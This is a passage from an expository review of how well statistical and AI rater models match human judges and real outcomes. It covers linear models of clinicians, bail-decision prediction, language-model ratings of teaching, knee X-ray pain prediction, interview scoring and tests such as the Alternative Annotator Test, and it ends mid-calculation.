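Goldberg attributed the gain to the regression keeping the judge's policy and dropping the random error. Robyn Dawes, a psychologist who had found a similar gain for a graduate admissions committee, had published the same explanation in 1971. He withdrew it a year later in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), writing "I was wrong." He had realised that any linear model might beat the judges, whether or not its weights came from an expert.

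Dawes had an assistant build models with random weights. They put the cues on a common scale and arranged each so that a higher value predicted a higher outcome. Then they drew the size of each weight at random from a bell curve, repeating this 10,000 times for each task. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) compares the results for five sets of judgements. The table gives the average correlation with the outcome. Its last column is for a regression fitted to recorded outcomes and tested on new cases.

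| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, by 29 psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, by 80 Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, by 41 Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
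| Values assigned to ellipses in a laboratory | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Random weights beat the average judge on four tasks and tied on the fifth. They beat the models of the judges on three tasks and did worse on two. Equal weights beat the models of the judges every time. On three of four tasks, they also beat the regression fitted to the outcomes, which had too few cases to estimate its weights well.

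Random weights do well because predictions change little when the weights change, as long as each weight has the right sign. Take two uncorrelated cues, X and Y, each with a variance of 1. One judge uses 2X + Y and another uses X + 2Y, so they disagree about which cue matters more. Their predictions each have a variance of 5 and a covariance of 4, so they correlate at 0.80. If the cues themselves correlate at 0.5, the correlation between the predictions rises to 0.93. Equal weights do better than random ones because they amount to the average of all the random models, and averaging cancels the random differences between the weights.

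Dawes concluded that beating the judge is not enough to show that a model has captured the judge's expertise. The model should also beat models whose weights came from somewhere else, and the models in his table mostly didn't. The experts contributed their knowledge of which cues to look at and whether each one predicted a higher or lower outcome. Dawes was tentative about this in 1972, and the judges' weights did better than random ones on two of the five tasks, so the models may have captured some of the judges' knowledge of the cues' relative importance.

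The experimenters set each ellipse's value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the three products, so the effect of each feature depended on the other two. Yet adding the features with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.97 with the true values. A linear model would therefore fit almost perfectly even if a judge followed the multiplying rule exactly. Dawes concluded that linear models are poor theories of human judgement because they fit too easily. For any rater model, close agreement with the ratings is weak evidence that the model responds to the features in the way the raters do.

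A model of a judge's overall ratings can also discard what the judge does well, such as identifying predictive features. Dawes describes a study by Hillel Einhorn in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They coded features of each biopsy and then rated overall severity. The severity ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression of survival time on the coded features did predict it. A model of the severity ratings would have been as useless for predicting survival as the ratings themselves.

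### Results from 52 tasks

In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 judgement tasks and 1,110 judges, with a model of each judge. They left out studies in which judges received feedback, since people outside the laboratory rarely get it. They defined the gain from using a model as the model's correlation with the outcome minus the judge's.

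| Group | Tasks | Mean gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 52 | 0.07 | 0.01 to 0.13 |
| Experts | 32 | 0.03 | −0.07 to 0.10 |
| Novices | 20 | 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.20 |
| Objective outcome, such as bankruptcy | 33 | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| Test score | 15 | 0.07 | −0.08 to 0.21 |
| Subjective outcome, such as a faculty rating | 4 | 0.03 | −0.19 to 0.25 |

The subjective group had only four tasks, so its smaller gain could easily be due to chance. The result is therefore weak evidence about essay scorers and reward models, which are usually judged against another person's opinion.

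The intervals are probably too wide. If the tasks differed only by chance, the usual statistic for variation between studies would be about 51, but Kaufmann and Wittmann obtained 14. Their formula apparently overstates the random error in a gain, perhaps because the judge and the model are tested on the same cases, so chance affects their results in much the same way. The lack of statistically significant variation is therefore poor evidence that all tasks are alike. The individual gains range from −0.19 to 0.73.

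The gains that Kaufmann and Wittmann list are positive for 35 tasks, zero when rounded to two decimals for six, and negative for 11, although they report 42 positive gains in their text. The two largest gains, 0.73 and 0.67, come from one study with only eight students. Leaving out all four tasks from that study would lower the overall mean to about 0.06.

The worst results for the models come from a 1963 study by Lawrence Grebstein. Ten clinicians with different amounts of experience and five students estimated the intelligence of 30 people from ten scores on the Rorschach inkblot test. The models did worse than the judges by 0.17 and 0.14 for the clinicians and by 0.19 for the students. The judges may have done better because they noticed combinations of scores that a weighted sum can't express. In another study, however, ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 people from inkblots,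 and their models did better than they did by 0.05. Grebstein's regressions had only three cases per cue, so chance may account for some of the difference.

Models were also less accurate than managers predicting which life insurance salesmen would succeed (−0.08), students forecasting sales (−0.07) and polygraph examiners judging who had stolen something (−0.06). In four weather forecasting tasks, the gain was zero. The equation predicts this for very consistent judges, because a model has almost no inconsistency to remove.

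Whether experts or their models predict better can depend on how an analyst codes the cues. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to use five financial ratios to pick out the 30 of 60 firms that would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and their models 72%, and 77% of the officers were more accurate than their own models. Several of the ratios were very unevenly distributed, so a few extreme firms could distort a regression. Dawes reports that when Goldberg rescaled these ratios and reanalysed the data, 72% of the models were more accurate than their officers. Kaufmann and Wittmann include the reanalysis, with a gain of 0.03. A single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly, which was better than either version of the models.

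Karelaia and Hogarth found a similar overall gain, 0.09, in a rather different collection of tasks. The judges could learn over repeated trials in 186 of the 259 task environments, and 208 of the environments were laboratory tasks. (The version published in 2008 counts 249 environments.) The gain was 0.11 for novices, 0.05 for people with some training and 0.01 for experts. It was 0.10 in the laboratory and 0.06 in the field. The two meta-analyses share many studies, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Two of Kaufmann and Wittmann's tasks also appear to use Goldberg's data.

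Both suggest that experts have little to gain, but this finding is uncertain because it depends on how the gain is calculated. When Kaufmann and Wittmann averaged the lens model statistics over 44 of the tasks and calculated the gain from those averages, it was 0.13 for experts and 0.02 for novices. Correcting for measurement error raised these figures to 0.22 and 0.17, and the overall gain to 0.23. Kaufmann and Wittmann consider the corrected estimates more accurate, but they apply to judgements and outcomes measured without error, which no user of a model will have.

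Overfitting has the opposite effect and inflates the measured gain, because both meta-analyses rely mostly on regressions tested on the cases used to fit them. In Goldberg's data on 200 patients, the gain fell from 0.05 to 0.01 when he fitted the models to 33 cases and tested them on others. Several of the studies had about 40 cases and 19 cues, or about two cases per cue, compared with Goldberg's three. An average gain of 0.07 could shrink considerably on new cases, and for experts it might disappear.

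### Forecasting without outcome data

Goldberg reasoned that if models beat judges where outcomes are available, they probably also do so where outcomes are unavailable. A recent experiment simulated the lack of outcomes by withholding them from the judges and the models. In *Improving out-of-population prediction*, Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,440 Americans online and preregistered their analyses. Each participant estimated, without feedback, the average high temperature in every month for three cities: one in the United States, one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere and one in the southern hemisphere. Half of the participants could first consult a temperature curve for an American city of their choice.

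The researchers then replaced each participant's 12 estimates for a city with a smooth curve fitted to them, producing 4,320 curves, one for each participant and city. Measured against weather records, the curves reduced the average error by 0.75°F for participants who had worked unaided and by 0.63°F for those who had seen an American city's curve, about 5% of the original error in each case. Seeing the American curve helped more than smoothing did. Participants who saw one had an average error of 12.7°F, compared with 16.1°F for those who worked unaided. Smoothing helped most for southern cities, where participants' errors were largest, and had no clear effect for American ones.

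The sample is large and the effect is hard to dispute, but the experiment tests only part of what a rater model has to do. Each curve was fitted to a participant's estimates for 12 months and then used to replace those same estimates. The experiment did not test whether a curve could predict estimates the participant hadn't made, whereas an essay scorer has to mark new essays. Hardy and colleagues also found that replacing each estimate with the average of the estimates for the months on either side worked about as well, which suggests that the benefit came from smoothing out random errors. Smoothing cannot correct a mistaken belief, so if a participant thinks that July is hot in Sydney, the curve will still show high temperatures in July.

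### Bail judges and missing outcomes

The raters in most of these studies had nothing at stake, and their ratings affected nobody. American bail judges, by contrast, decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and the decision depends on a forecast of what the defendant would do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used a large set of these decisions to train one algorithm to predict how defendants would behave and another to predict what the judges would decide. The second algorithm is a predicted judge, which treats each case as judges usually treat cases with similar files.

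A judge's actual decisions differ from the predicted ones because of things that aren't in the file, such as the defendant's manner in court or the judge's mood that day. These differences would improve decisions if they reflected real insight, but Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that a key problem seems to be that judges respond to noise as if it were signal. Goldberg gave much the same explanation for his psychologists, while this study used a flexible algorithm and examined decisions with serious consequences.

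Accuracy is harder to measure here than in Goldberg's study, because the judges' decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. If a judge jails a defendant, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files, but a judge sees differences between them in court, jails 50 and releases 50. Five of those released commit a crime. An analyst who assumes that the jailed defendants would have behaved the same way expects ten of the 100 to offend if all are released. But if the differences the judge saw do predict crime, and 20 of the jailed defendants would have offended, the true figure is 25. The analyst would then underestimate how well the judge chose whom to jail.

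Researchers can partly get around this problem where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 180 offend, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 150 offend. The analyst uses the model to pick another 100 people to jail from the lenient judge's 900. If 50 of those 100 went on to offend, the model's rule releases 800 people, of whom 130 offend, 20 fewer than under the strict judge. The outcomes for all 900 are on record because the lenient judge released them. The method can only test rules that jail more people than the most lenient judge does, and it fails if the judges receive different kinds of cases.

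Judges may also care about more than the outcome the analyst chose. A judge who worries mainly about violence will look inaccurate on a measure that counts every missed court date. The predicted judge will also reflect that concern, so comparing the judge with it is somewhat fairer than comparing the judge with an algorithm trained to predict missed court dates.

Selective outcomes also affect the admissions example in Dawes's table. The committee's ratings correlated at only 0.19 with later faculty ratings, but the committee had admitted all 23 students in the sample. Applicants it rated poorly never enrolled, so correct rejections couldn't count in its favour. The equal-weights formula was probably affected less because it had not selected the students. Goldberg's comparison doesn't have this problem because his psychologists' ratings were not used to make decisions. However, it covers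 only patients with clear diagnoses, so it provides little evidence about the doubtful cases for which a clinic would most want help.

### What the comparison can establish

With recorded outcomes and fresh cases, this design can show whether a regression combines a given set of cues better than the person it copies. In most of the studies, people had already chosen the cues, and often they had also turned observations into numbers. Karelaia and Hogarth found a gain of 0.10 where researchers supplied the values of the cues and only 0.05 where judges had to find or infer them. C was 0.03 in the first group and 0.13 in the second, which suggests that judges in the second group were using information the researchers hadn't recorded. So the results don't justify replacing a teacher who reads an essay with a formula that needs someone else to assess the essay's argument first.

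Even if a model's predictions correlate better with outcomes than a judge's do, the judge's pass mark may not suit the model. Dawes defended correlation because most selection is comparative. A school with 20 places wants the best 20 applicants, so only the ranking matters. But a regression's predictions vary less than the judgements it was fitted to. With Goldberg's consistency of 0.77, their standard deviation is 77% of the judge's. If the cut-off is one standard deviation above the judge's mean, the judge passes about 16% of people and the model about 10%, even if the model ranks them more accurately. Someone has to rescale the model's scores or set a new cut-off.

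The recorded outcome may also be a human judgement. The diagnoses in Goldberg's study came from other clinicians, and if those clinicians shared a bias with the 29 psychologists, a model that reproduced the bias would have looked more valid than it was. Survival times and bankruptcies are less prone to this problem, though each captures only part of what a doctor or a banker is judging.

An analyst can measure Rₛ without any outcomes, because it depends only on the judgements and the cues. Rₛ would show roughly how much inconsistency a model could remove, but it had no relationship to accuracy among Goldberg's psychologists. G and C determine whether the model is any good and whether it beats the judge, and they can't be calculated without recorded outcomes.

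## Language and image models checked against outcomes and independent experts

Someone had to choose and record the cues for the regressions that Goldberg and others fitted. Neural networks can work directly from a lesson transcript, an X-ray or a video, so they may use information that a short list of cues leaves out. They may also respond to habits of speech or features of an image that have nothing to do with the construct. To tell which is happening, researchers need a criterion other than the ratings the model would replace.

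### Lesson ratings and children's learning

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate transcripts of fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons. The lessons came from an earlier study that covered roughly 350 teachers in four American school districts and measured how much each teacher's students learned. The models rated seven aspects of teaching, such as how well the teacher managed behaviour and whether the teacher got to the root of students' mistakes. Each model received a plain prompt, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one with extra detail from the rubric, which produced about 103,000 ratings in total. Trained and certified observers had already rated the same lessons from video.

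Hardy and Kim measured learning by value added, an estimate of how much a teacher contributed to students' progress over a year. An analyst predicts each student's end-of-year test score from earlier scores, background and classmates, then averages the differences between actual and predicted scores across the class. If similar students elsewhere would average 500 points and this teacher's students average 510, the teacher's value added is 10 points. Hardy and Kim used value added on two tests, the state's own and a low-stakes one from the earlier study. They call these measures the gold standard for estimating teachers' effects, but also noisy, about as accurate as predicting a baseball pitcher's results from one season to the next.

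Hardy and Kim compared ratings with learning using Kendall's tau, which measures how often two sets of scores put things in the same order. Each possible pair of lessons counts +1 if the model gives the higher rating to the lesson whose teacher had the higher value added, −1 if it gives that lesson the lower rating, and 0 if there is a tie. Tau is the total divided by the number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. Without ties, a tau of 0.2 means that 60% of the pairs are in the same order and 40% in the opposite order. For learning, they also corrected tau for noise in the value-added measures. The correction enlarges every tau, positive or negative, by the same factor.

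The observers' own ratings were only weakly related to learning, with taus between 0.03 and 0.14 on the four tasks in the main analysis. A weak relationship is to be expected when the rating covers one short stretch of one lesson and the outcome is a whole year's progress. The relationship passed all seven of Hardy and Kim's robustness checks for three of the tasks, but only five for the remediation of students' errors.

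The language models agreed with one another more than they agreed with the observers. Each model's ratings were also more strongly correlated across tasks than the observers' were, which suggests the ratings mostly reflected one general idea of good teaching. Models that agreed more closely with the observers were not correspondingly better at identifying the teachers whose students learned more, and many were worse. For remediation, the median tau between ratings and student learning was about −0.15, so the models tended to give higher ratings to teachers whose students learned less. Some smaller or older models did slightly better on learning while agreeing less with the observers. Hardy and Kim suspect that these models' ratings depended not on the rubric but on superficial features that happened to correlate with higher gains. Models built for step-by-step reasoning did no better than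 similar models that were not.

Such results are consistent with the bound on correlations. When raters correlate with an outcome at 0.1, a model that correlates with those raters at 0.9 could have any correlation with the outcome from −0.34 to 0.52. The models here agreed with the observers far less than that, so that agreement placed almost no limit on how the models could correlate with learning.

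### Why combining models made things worse

Averaging the ratings of Goldberg's 29 psychologists had made them more accurate, but Hardy and Kim found that combining language models' ratings could make them less accurate. They tried two kinds of ensemble. One weighted each model's ratings by its score on a test of teaching knowledge. For remediation, this lowered the median tau with learning from about −0.15 to −0.28. If there were no ties and no correction for noise, a tau of −0.28 would mean that the ensemble put 64% of pairs in the wrong order. The other kind used only the transcripts on which all three of its models gave the same rating. For behaviour management, its tau with learning fell below −0.2.

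The arithmetic is the same as for the psychologists. Suppose k raters all correlate with one another at ρ, and each correlates with the outcome at v. The average of their ratings then correlates with the outcome at

v × √(k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

The square root is greater than 1 whenever the raters are less than perfectly correlated, so averaging moves a positive or negative correlation with the outcome further from zero. With ten models, ρ = 0.4 and v = −0.15, the average would correlate with the outcome at −0.22. An ensemble is therefore a good idea only when there is evidence that what its members have in common is valid, and agreement between them isn't evidence of that.

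### How much the negative results prove

In an appendix, Hardy and Kim adjusted value added for differences between districts, schools, classes and teachers, and for how typical each lesson was of its teacher. The average relationship with learning was then negative on all seven tasks.

| Aspect of teaching | Average tau with adjusted learning gains | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour management | −0.36 | −0.43 to −0.29 |
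| Remediation of students' errors | −0.23 | −0.28 to −0.18 |
| Teacher's explanations | −0.21 | −0.26 to −0.16 |
| Precision of mathematical language | −0.18 | −0.23 to −0.13 |
| Positive classroom climate | −0.14 | −0.21 to −0.07 |
| Instructional dialogue | −0.14 | −0.21 to −0.07 |
| Students' questions and reasoning | −0.12 | −0.17 to −0.07 |

Random noise can't easily explain these negative correlations, since it pulls correlations towards zero and not below it. But the intervals are probably too narrow. All the models rated the same lessons and tended to agree, so their results are much closer to one replication than to 16. If something peculiar to this sample linked a certain style of talk to low gains, most of the 16 models would be wrong in the same direction.

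The adjustment is also debatable because it removes differences in teachers' knowledge of mathematics, among other things. If knowledgeable teachers sound better in a transcript and their students learn more, the adjustment removes some cases in which the models were right. But the adjustment can't be the whole explanation, because the models' ratings of remediation were negatively related to learning even before any adjustment.

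Hardy and Kim attribute much of the problem to language models' shared training, since almost no real classroom talk is available on the internet. To test this, they divided up the variation in the squared difference between ratings and learning gains. The choice of model accounted for about 7% and the choice of prompt for about 2%, so they expect little from switching models or rewording prompts. This part of the argument seems to me too weak to support the rest.

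The interval for the prompt's share was wide, from 0% to 58%, because there were only three prompts. The largest identifiable shares, 19% and 14%, came from particular models or prompts going wrong on particular lessons, a pattern that is hard to attribute to a single shared flaw. A second analysis, which tracked whether ratings were too high or too low, found more error in common.

The models also had less information than the observers, who watched video, and some were as old as GPT-3.5. The study is good evidence against using ratings from prompted models of this kind to pick the teachers whose students learn most. It is weaker evidence that the teaching these models rate highly is harmful, and it covers only two grades and one subject.

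### Models trained on the observers' ratings

Developers can also train a model on the observers' scores. In *All that Glitters*, Hardy (2025) did this with encoders, a type of neural network that turns text into numbers, using lessons from the same data set. Hardy compared the encoders' ratings with those that other researchers had collected by prompting a GPT model. On all 13 aspects of mathematics teaching, the encoders' ratings of new lessons correlated better with a randomly chosen observer's ratings than another observer's ratings did.

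The table covers the four aspects that the GPT model also rated. The first three columns of figures give the rank correlation with a random observer. The last three give generalisability, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from lasting differences between teachers.

| Aspect of teaching | Observers: correlation | Encoders: correlation | GPT: correlation | Observers: generalisability | Encoders: generalisability | GPT: generalisability |
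|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Precision of language | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Remediation of errors | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Questions and reasoning | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

For explanations, the encoders scored much higher than the observers on correlation, but their ratings gave no detectable information about which teachers generally explain things well. Hardy suggests that the encoders had found patterns of speech that go with high scores in a particular lesson but aren't specific to good explanation. A school therefore couldn't use these ratings to identify teachers who need help with their explanations.

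Hardy also correlated an observer's rating of one lesson with a model's rating of a different lesson by the same teacher, then corrected for the unreliability of both ratings. This test is harder because a model can't pass it by responding to quirks of a single transcript. The encoders did well on language and remediation and failed on explanations, and their results on questions and reasoning were less clear. But when reliability is this low, the correction turns small differences in the observed correlation into large ones. With generalisabilities of 0.13 and 0.10, an observed correlation of 0.11 becomes 0.96, and one of 0.05 becomes 0.44.

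Another analysis estimated how severe each rater was towards Black and White teachers whose lessons deserved the same score. The encoders were at least as fair as the observers on the four aspects in the table, and the GPT model was generally less fair. But all the encoders were biased against Black teachers on developing mathematical generalisations, an aspect not in the table. The encoders had few examples of top-scoring lessons to learn from on this aspect, because fewer than 1% of the training lessons had received the top score.

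In Hardy's statistical projections, one administrator who watched two lessons with help from several encoders could produce ratings as dependable as those from two administrators who each watched five, with 80% fewer observations. Adding the GPT model's ratings was projected to make human ratings less dependable. Hardy advises against using even the encoders in schools yet.

There is some evidence that the trained models' ratings are related to learning, which dependability alone does not guarantee. Hardy (2025), in *Measuring Teaching with LLMs*, found that the overall scores of models trained for this task aligned with teachers' value added, although scores for individual aspects of teaching did not. So a transcript seems to contain some information about learning, and training on observers' ratings may help a model to use it. These overall scores are not quite comparable with the 16 prompted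 models' ratings, because an overall score averages out errors that affect a rating of a single aspect. Both results also come from the same project's teachers, so a second data set could give different results.

Other work supports the claim about reliability. According to the UW–Madison School of Education's *New research reveals whether AI can judge teaching as well as people*, models trained on text and audio gave more reliable scores than people on 11 of 18 measures of teaching, including clarity and classroom discourse. Those measures depend heavily on language, where one would expect a model to be more consistent than a tired observer.

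### Knee X-rays and patients' pain

In medicine, an expert's rating can sometimes be checked against the patient's own report. Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which was developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain could come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from something inside it that the grades don't measure.

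In a 2021 study, American researchers tested these explanations with X-rays from 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. They trained a neural network to predict from the X-ray alone the pain patients reported in each knee, without teaching it to copy the radiologists. They then tested it on 1,295 patients whose X-rays it had not seen.

Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients' on average. The gap was still 9.7 points among patients with the same grade from a radiologist, so the grades accounted for 9% of it. It fell to 6.1 points among patients with the same score from the network, so the network's scores accounted for 43%. The pattern was similar for income and education.

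| Gap in reported pain | Size in points | Share that the grades account for | Share that the network accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients and others | 10.6 | 9% (3% to 16%) | 43% (33% to 56%) |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 16% (5% to 29%) | 32% (18% to 50%) |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 8% (−1% to 18%) | 30% (18% to 44%) |

A network that could recognise a patient's race from an X-ray might also shrink the racial gap simply by predicting more pain for Black patients. The researchers found that their network's scores still predicted pain within racial groups, which shows that it had learned more than race. Stronger evidence comes from a network trained without Black patients, which could not have learned from them that Black patients report more pain. It still accounted for roughly a fifth of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the grades did. Networks trained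 on equally large but diverse samples accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grades on average, so the choice of patients mattered a great deal.

A model trained to reproduce the radiologists' grades would probably miss what the radiologists miss. This is an inference, since the researchers didn't test such a model, but a perfect copy of the grades would account for 9% of the gap, just as the grades do. In a study that measured agreement with the radiologists, that copy would get a perfect score, and the network trained on pain would score lower wherever it differed from them.

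The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, and the grades only 10%. Nobody knows which features of the knee the network was using. Under a simulated rule that used its scores in place of the grades, the share of Black patients' knees eligible for surgery would have risen from 11% to 22%, but the study had no evidence on whether the additional patients would benefit. Reported pain is a good criterion for whether the grades miss something that hurts, but a rule for deciding who should have an operation would need to be checked against how patients fare afterwards.

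### Job interviews and hiring decisions

Employers use automatic scoring to screen recorded video interviews, and some evidence supports the models in this use too. *Grading video interviews with fairness considerations* (2020) compared automatic scores for positive emotion, confidence and engagement with the judgements of staff at three companies in India and China, who had not seen the scores. All the applicants were seeking product engineering jobs.

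| Company | Applicants | What the staff did | Correlation with the three scores combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59 | Interviewed applicants separately and hired some | 0.40 |
| B | 226 | Interviewed applicants separately and hired some | 0.29 |
| C | 56 | Rated the same videos on a three-point scale | 0.56 |

The first two results are more impressive, because the staff based their decisions on a different interview. The third is closer to an ordinary agreement study. All three are probably a little high, because the regressions that combined the scores were fitted to the same applicants. A standard correction reduces them to about 0.34, 0.27 and 0.52. But a decision to hire or reject has only two values, which limits how high a correlation can go, as it did with Goldberg's diagnoses.

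It is hard to say whether 0.3 or 0.4 is good enough to replace a human interviewer without knowing how well a second interviewer would have predicted the same decisions. A more serious problem with the criterion is that if interviewers favour people who seem confident, a score for confidence will predict their decisions whether or not confident people make better engineers. The psychiatrists who associated suspiciousness with violence made a similar error. The paper leaves job performance, the outcome employers presumably care about, to future work.

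### A blind comparison of human and model coding

Many rating tasks have no outcome to check a model against. When researchers sort texts into categories, which they call coding, no later event shows which category was right. They usually judge a model by its agreement with human coders. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, instead asked an independent expert to choose between the model's coding and the human coders' without knowing which was which.

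The texts were 2,560 messages from teachers using an AI platform. Three trained people and five language models labelled them from a list of 72 codes, such as "Grading" or "Unit Planning", and could give each message as many codes as seemed appropriate. To measure agreement, Liu and colleagues divided the number of codes that two coders had both assigned by the number that either had assigned. If one coder chooses A and B and the other chooses B and C, the overlap is one third. Average overlap was 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and a model. Most researchers would conclude from this that the models were worse.

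The expert, an education researcher with school teaching experience, compared 555 pairs of codings, each with one by a person and one by a model. The expert had a preference in 515 pairs, choosing the human coding 51.5% of the time and the model coding 48.5%, a difference well within chance.

| Model | Overlap with human coders | Expert preferred the model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
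| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.32 | 58.8% | 48.6% to 68.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.34 | 57.8% | 47.7% to 67.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 49.1% | 39.2% to 59.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 39.8% | 30.3% to 49.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.28 | 37.3% | 27.9% to 47.4% |

The expert was evidently responding to something in the coding, although choosing at random would also produce an even split. Random choices would have given the five models similar results, and by a simple test on these figures, differences this large would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time. The expert may have been responding partly to completeness. GPT-4o left 41% of messages without any code, compared with 2% for the human coders, while the three most successful models assigned slightly more codes than people did.

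Agreement would have been a reasonable way to weed out weak models in this study, because the two models with the lowest overlap were also the two that the expert liked least. But it did not work for comparing models with people, because the overlap figures put every model well below the human coders, whereas the expert's choices put the best model about level with the best person.

The results for individual codes suggest why. The human coders agreed fairly well with one another about when a message concerned skills in English language arts. But when only a model or only a person had assigned that code, the expert endorsed 61% of the models' uses and 30% of the human ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that the people shared an overly narrow reading of the code. For "Tiered Scaffolding", which means giving different students different levels of support, the expert instead endorsed 86% of the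 human uses and 27% of the models'. Liu and colleagues recommend leaving 15 codes like this one to people, mostly ones that depend on a teacher's unstated intentions, and giving 12 others to models.

These recommendations rest on little data and one expert's opinion. The median code had only 18 disputed cases, and if those divide evenly between people and models, a gap of 31 percentage points would arise by chance about one time in five. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another expert might have sided with the human coders. Having a second expert judge the same pairs would show how much the result depends on the choice of expert.

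## Agreement studies and tests for replacing a rater

Goldberg had diagnoses to check his models against, and Hardy and Kim had learning gains. Most people who want to use a rater model have nothing comparable. A school that wants to compare an essay scorer with next year's marks has to wait a year and keep track of its students. Outcomes such as violence or bankruptcy are rare, so a study of them needs many cases. For most chatbot answers, no later event will show how helpful they were. A second set of human ratings takes only a few days and a modest budget, so evaluators usually have some people rate a sample of items and compare their ratings with the model's ratings of the same items.

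To decide how much agreement is enough, testing companies have relied on fixed thresholds. More recently, researchers have proposed statistical tests that compare the model with the raters it would replace.

### Thresholds for essay scorers

Williamson, Xi and Breyer of the Educational Testing Service set out the best-known thresholds in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012).

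| What the evaluator checks | Threshold | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between scorer and human rater | Weighted kappa and correlation of at least 0.70 | Scores that contain more noise than signal |
| Loss compared with a second human rater | At most 0.10 below the agreement between two humans | A scorer that reaches 0.70 on an easy task but is clearly worse than a person |
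| Difference in average score | At most 0.15 standard deviations | A scorer that is too harsh or too lenient overall |
| Difference in average score within a group of students | At most 0.10 standard deviations | Harshness towards one group that leniency towards another conceals |

A correlation of 0.70 means that the two sets of scores share about half their variance. Suppose two raters agree with each other at 0.85 and the scorer agrees with a rater at 0.73. The scorer meets the first threshold but fails the second, because its agreement with a rater is 0.12 lower than the raters' agreement with each other. The invented scorer that marked every essay one point too low correlated perfectly with the teacher, but its average was about one standard deviation too low, far outside the limit of 0.15.

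These thresholds are conventions, and how demanding they are depends on the raters' reliability, which is the problem PRMSE was meant to solve. They also don't account for sampling error. With 100 essays, an observed correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true value from about 0.62 to 0.81, so a scorer can pass or fail in a small study by chance.

Outside essay scoring, most fields don't have even a conventional threshold for acceptable agreement. A researcher who uses a language model to label news articles might report 60% agreement with the majority label, and readers couldn't tell whether another human would have agreed with it more often.

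### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a yes-or-no test of whether a model can replace human raters. They reason that the model only needs to be as good a choice as recruiting another person of the same kind. The test therefore compares the model with each human rater in turn, using the remaining raters as the standard. They recommend at least three raters, so that two remain to form a consensus when one is left out, and say that 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

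The evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each item, measure how well the model's label matches the labels from the remaining raters, and do the same for the person left out. With categories, the measure is the share of the remaining raters who chose the same label. With numerical ratings, it is the typical size of the difference, so smaller is better.
3. Work out the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
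4. Subtract an allowance, written ε, from the person's share, because the model is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the raters are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled workers such as trained students, and 0.1 if they are crowdworkers.
5. Use a paired t-test to check whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's reduced share.
6. Repeat this for every rater and correct the results for the number of tests.
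7. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of raters the model still beats after the correction. The model passes if it beats at least half.

Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo and a model each mark the same 100 short answers as pass or fail. The three people agree on 70 answers. The model agrees with them on 62 of those and disagrees on eight. On the remaining 30, one person disagrees with the other two.

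| Rater left out | Answers on which this rater was the odd one out | Of these, model sided with the majority | Model at least as good | Rater at least as good | p-value with ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 4 | 92% | 96% | 0.043 |
| Ben | 10 | 7 | 92% | 93% | 0.011 |
| Cleo | 14 | 11 | 92% | 89% | 0.002 |

When the evaluator leaves Ana out, Ben's and Cleo's marks are the standard. The model does worse than Ana on the eight answers where its mark differed from all three people's, because she matched both colleagues and it matched neither. It does better than Ana on the four answers where Ben and Cleo disagreed with her and its mark matched theirs. Ana and the model tie on all the other answers, either because they gave the same mark or because Ben and Cleo disagreed with each other. So the model does at least as well as Ana on 92 answers, and she does at least as well as the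 model on 96.

Ana's lead is 0.04, which is 0.06 less than the allowance. The standard error of the lead is 0.035, so

t = (0.04 − 0.10) ÷ 0.035 ≈ −1.7

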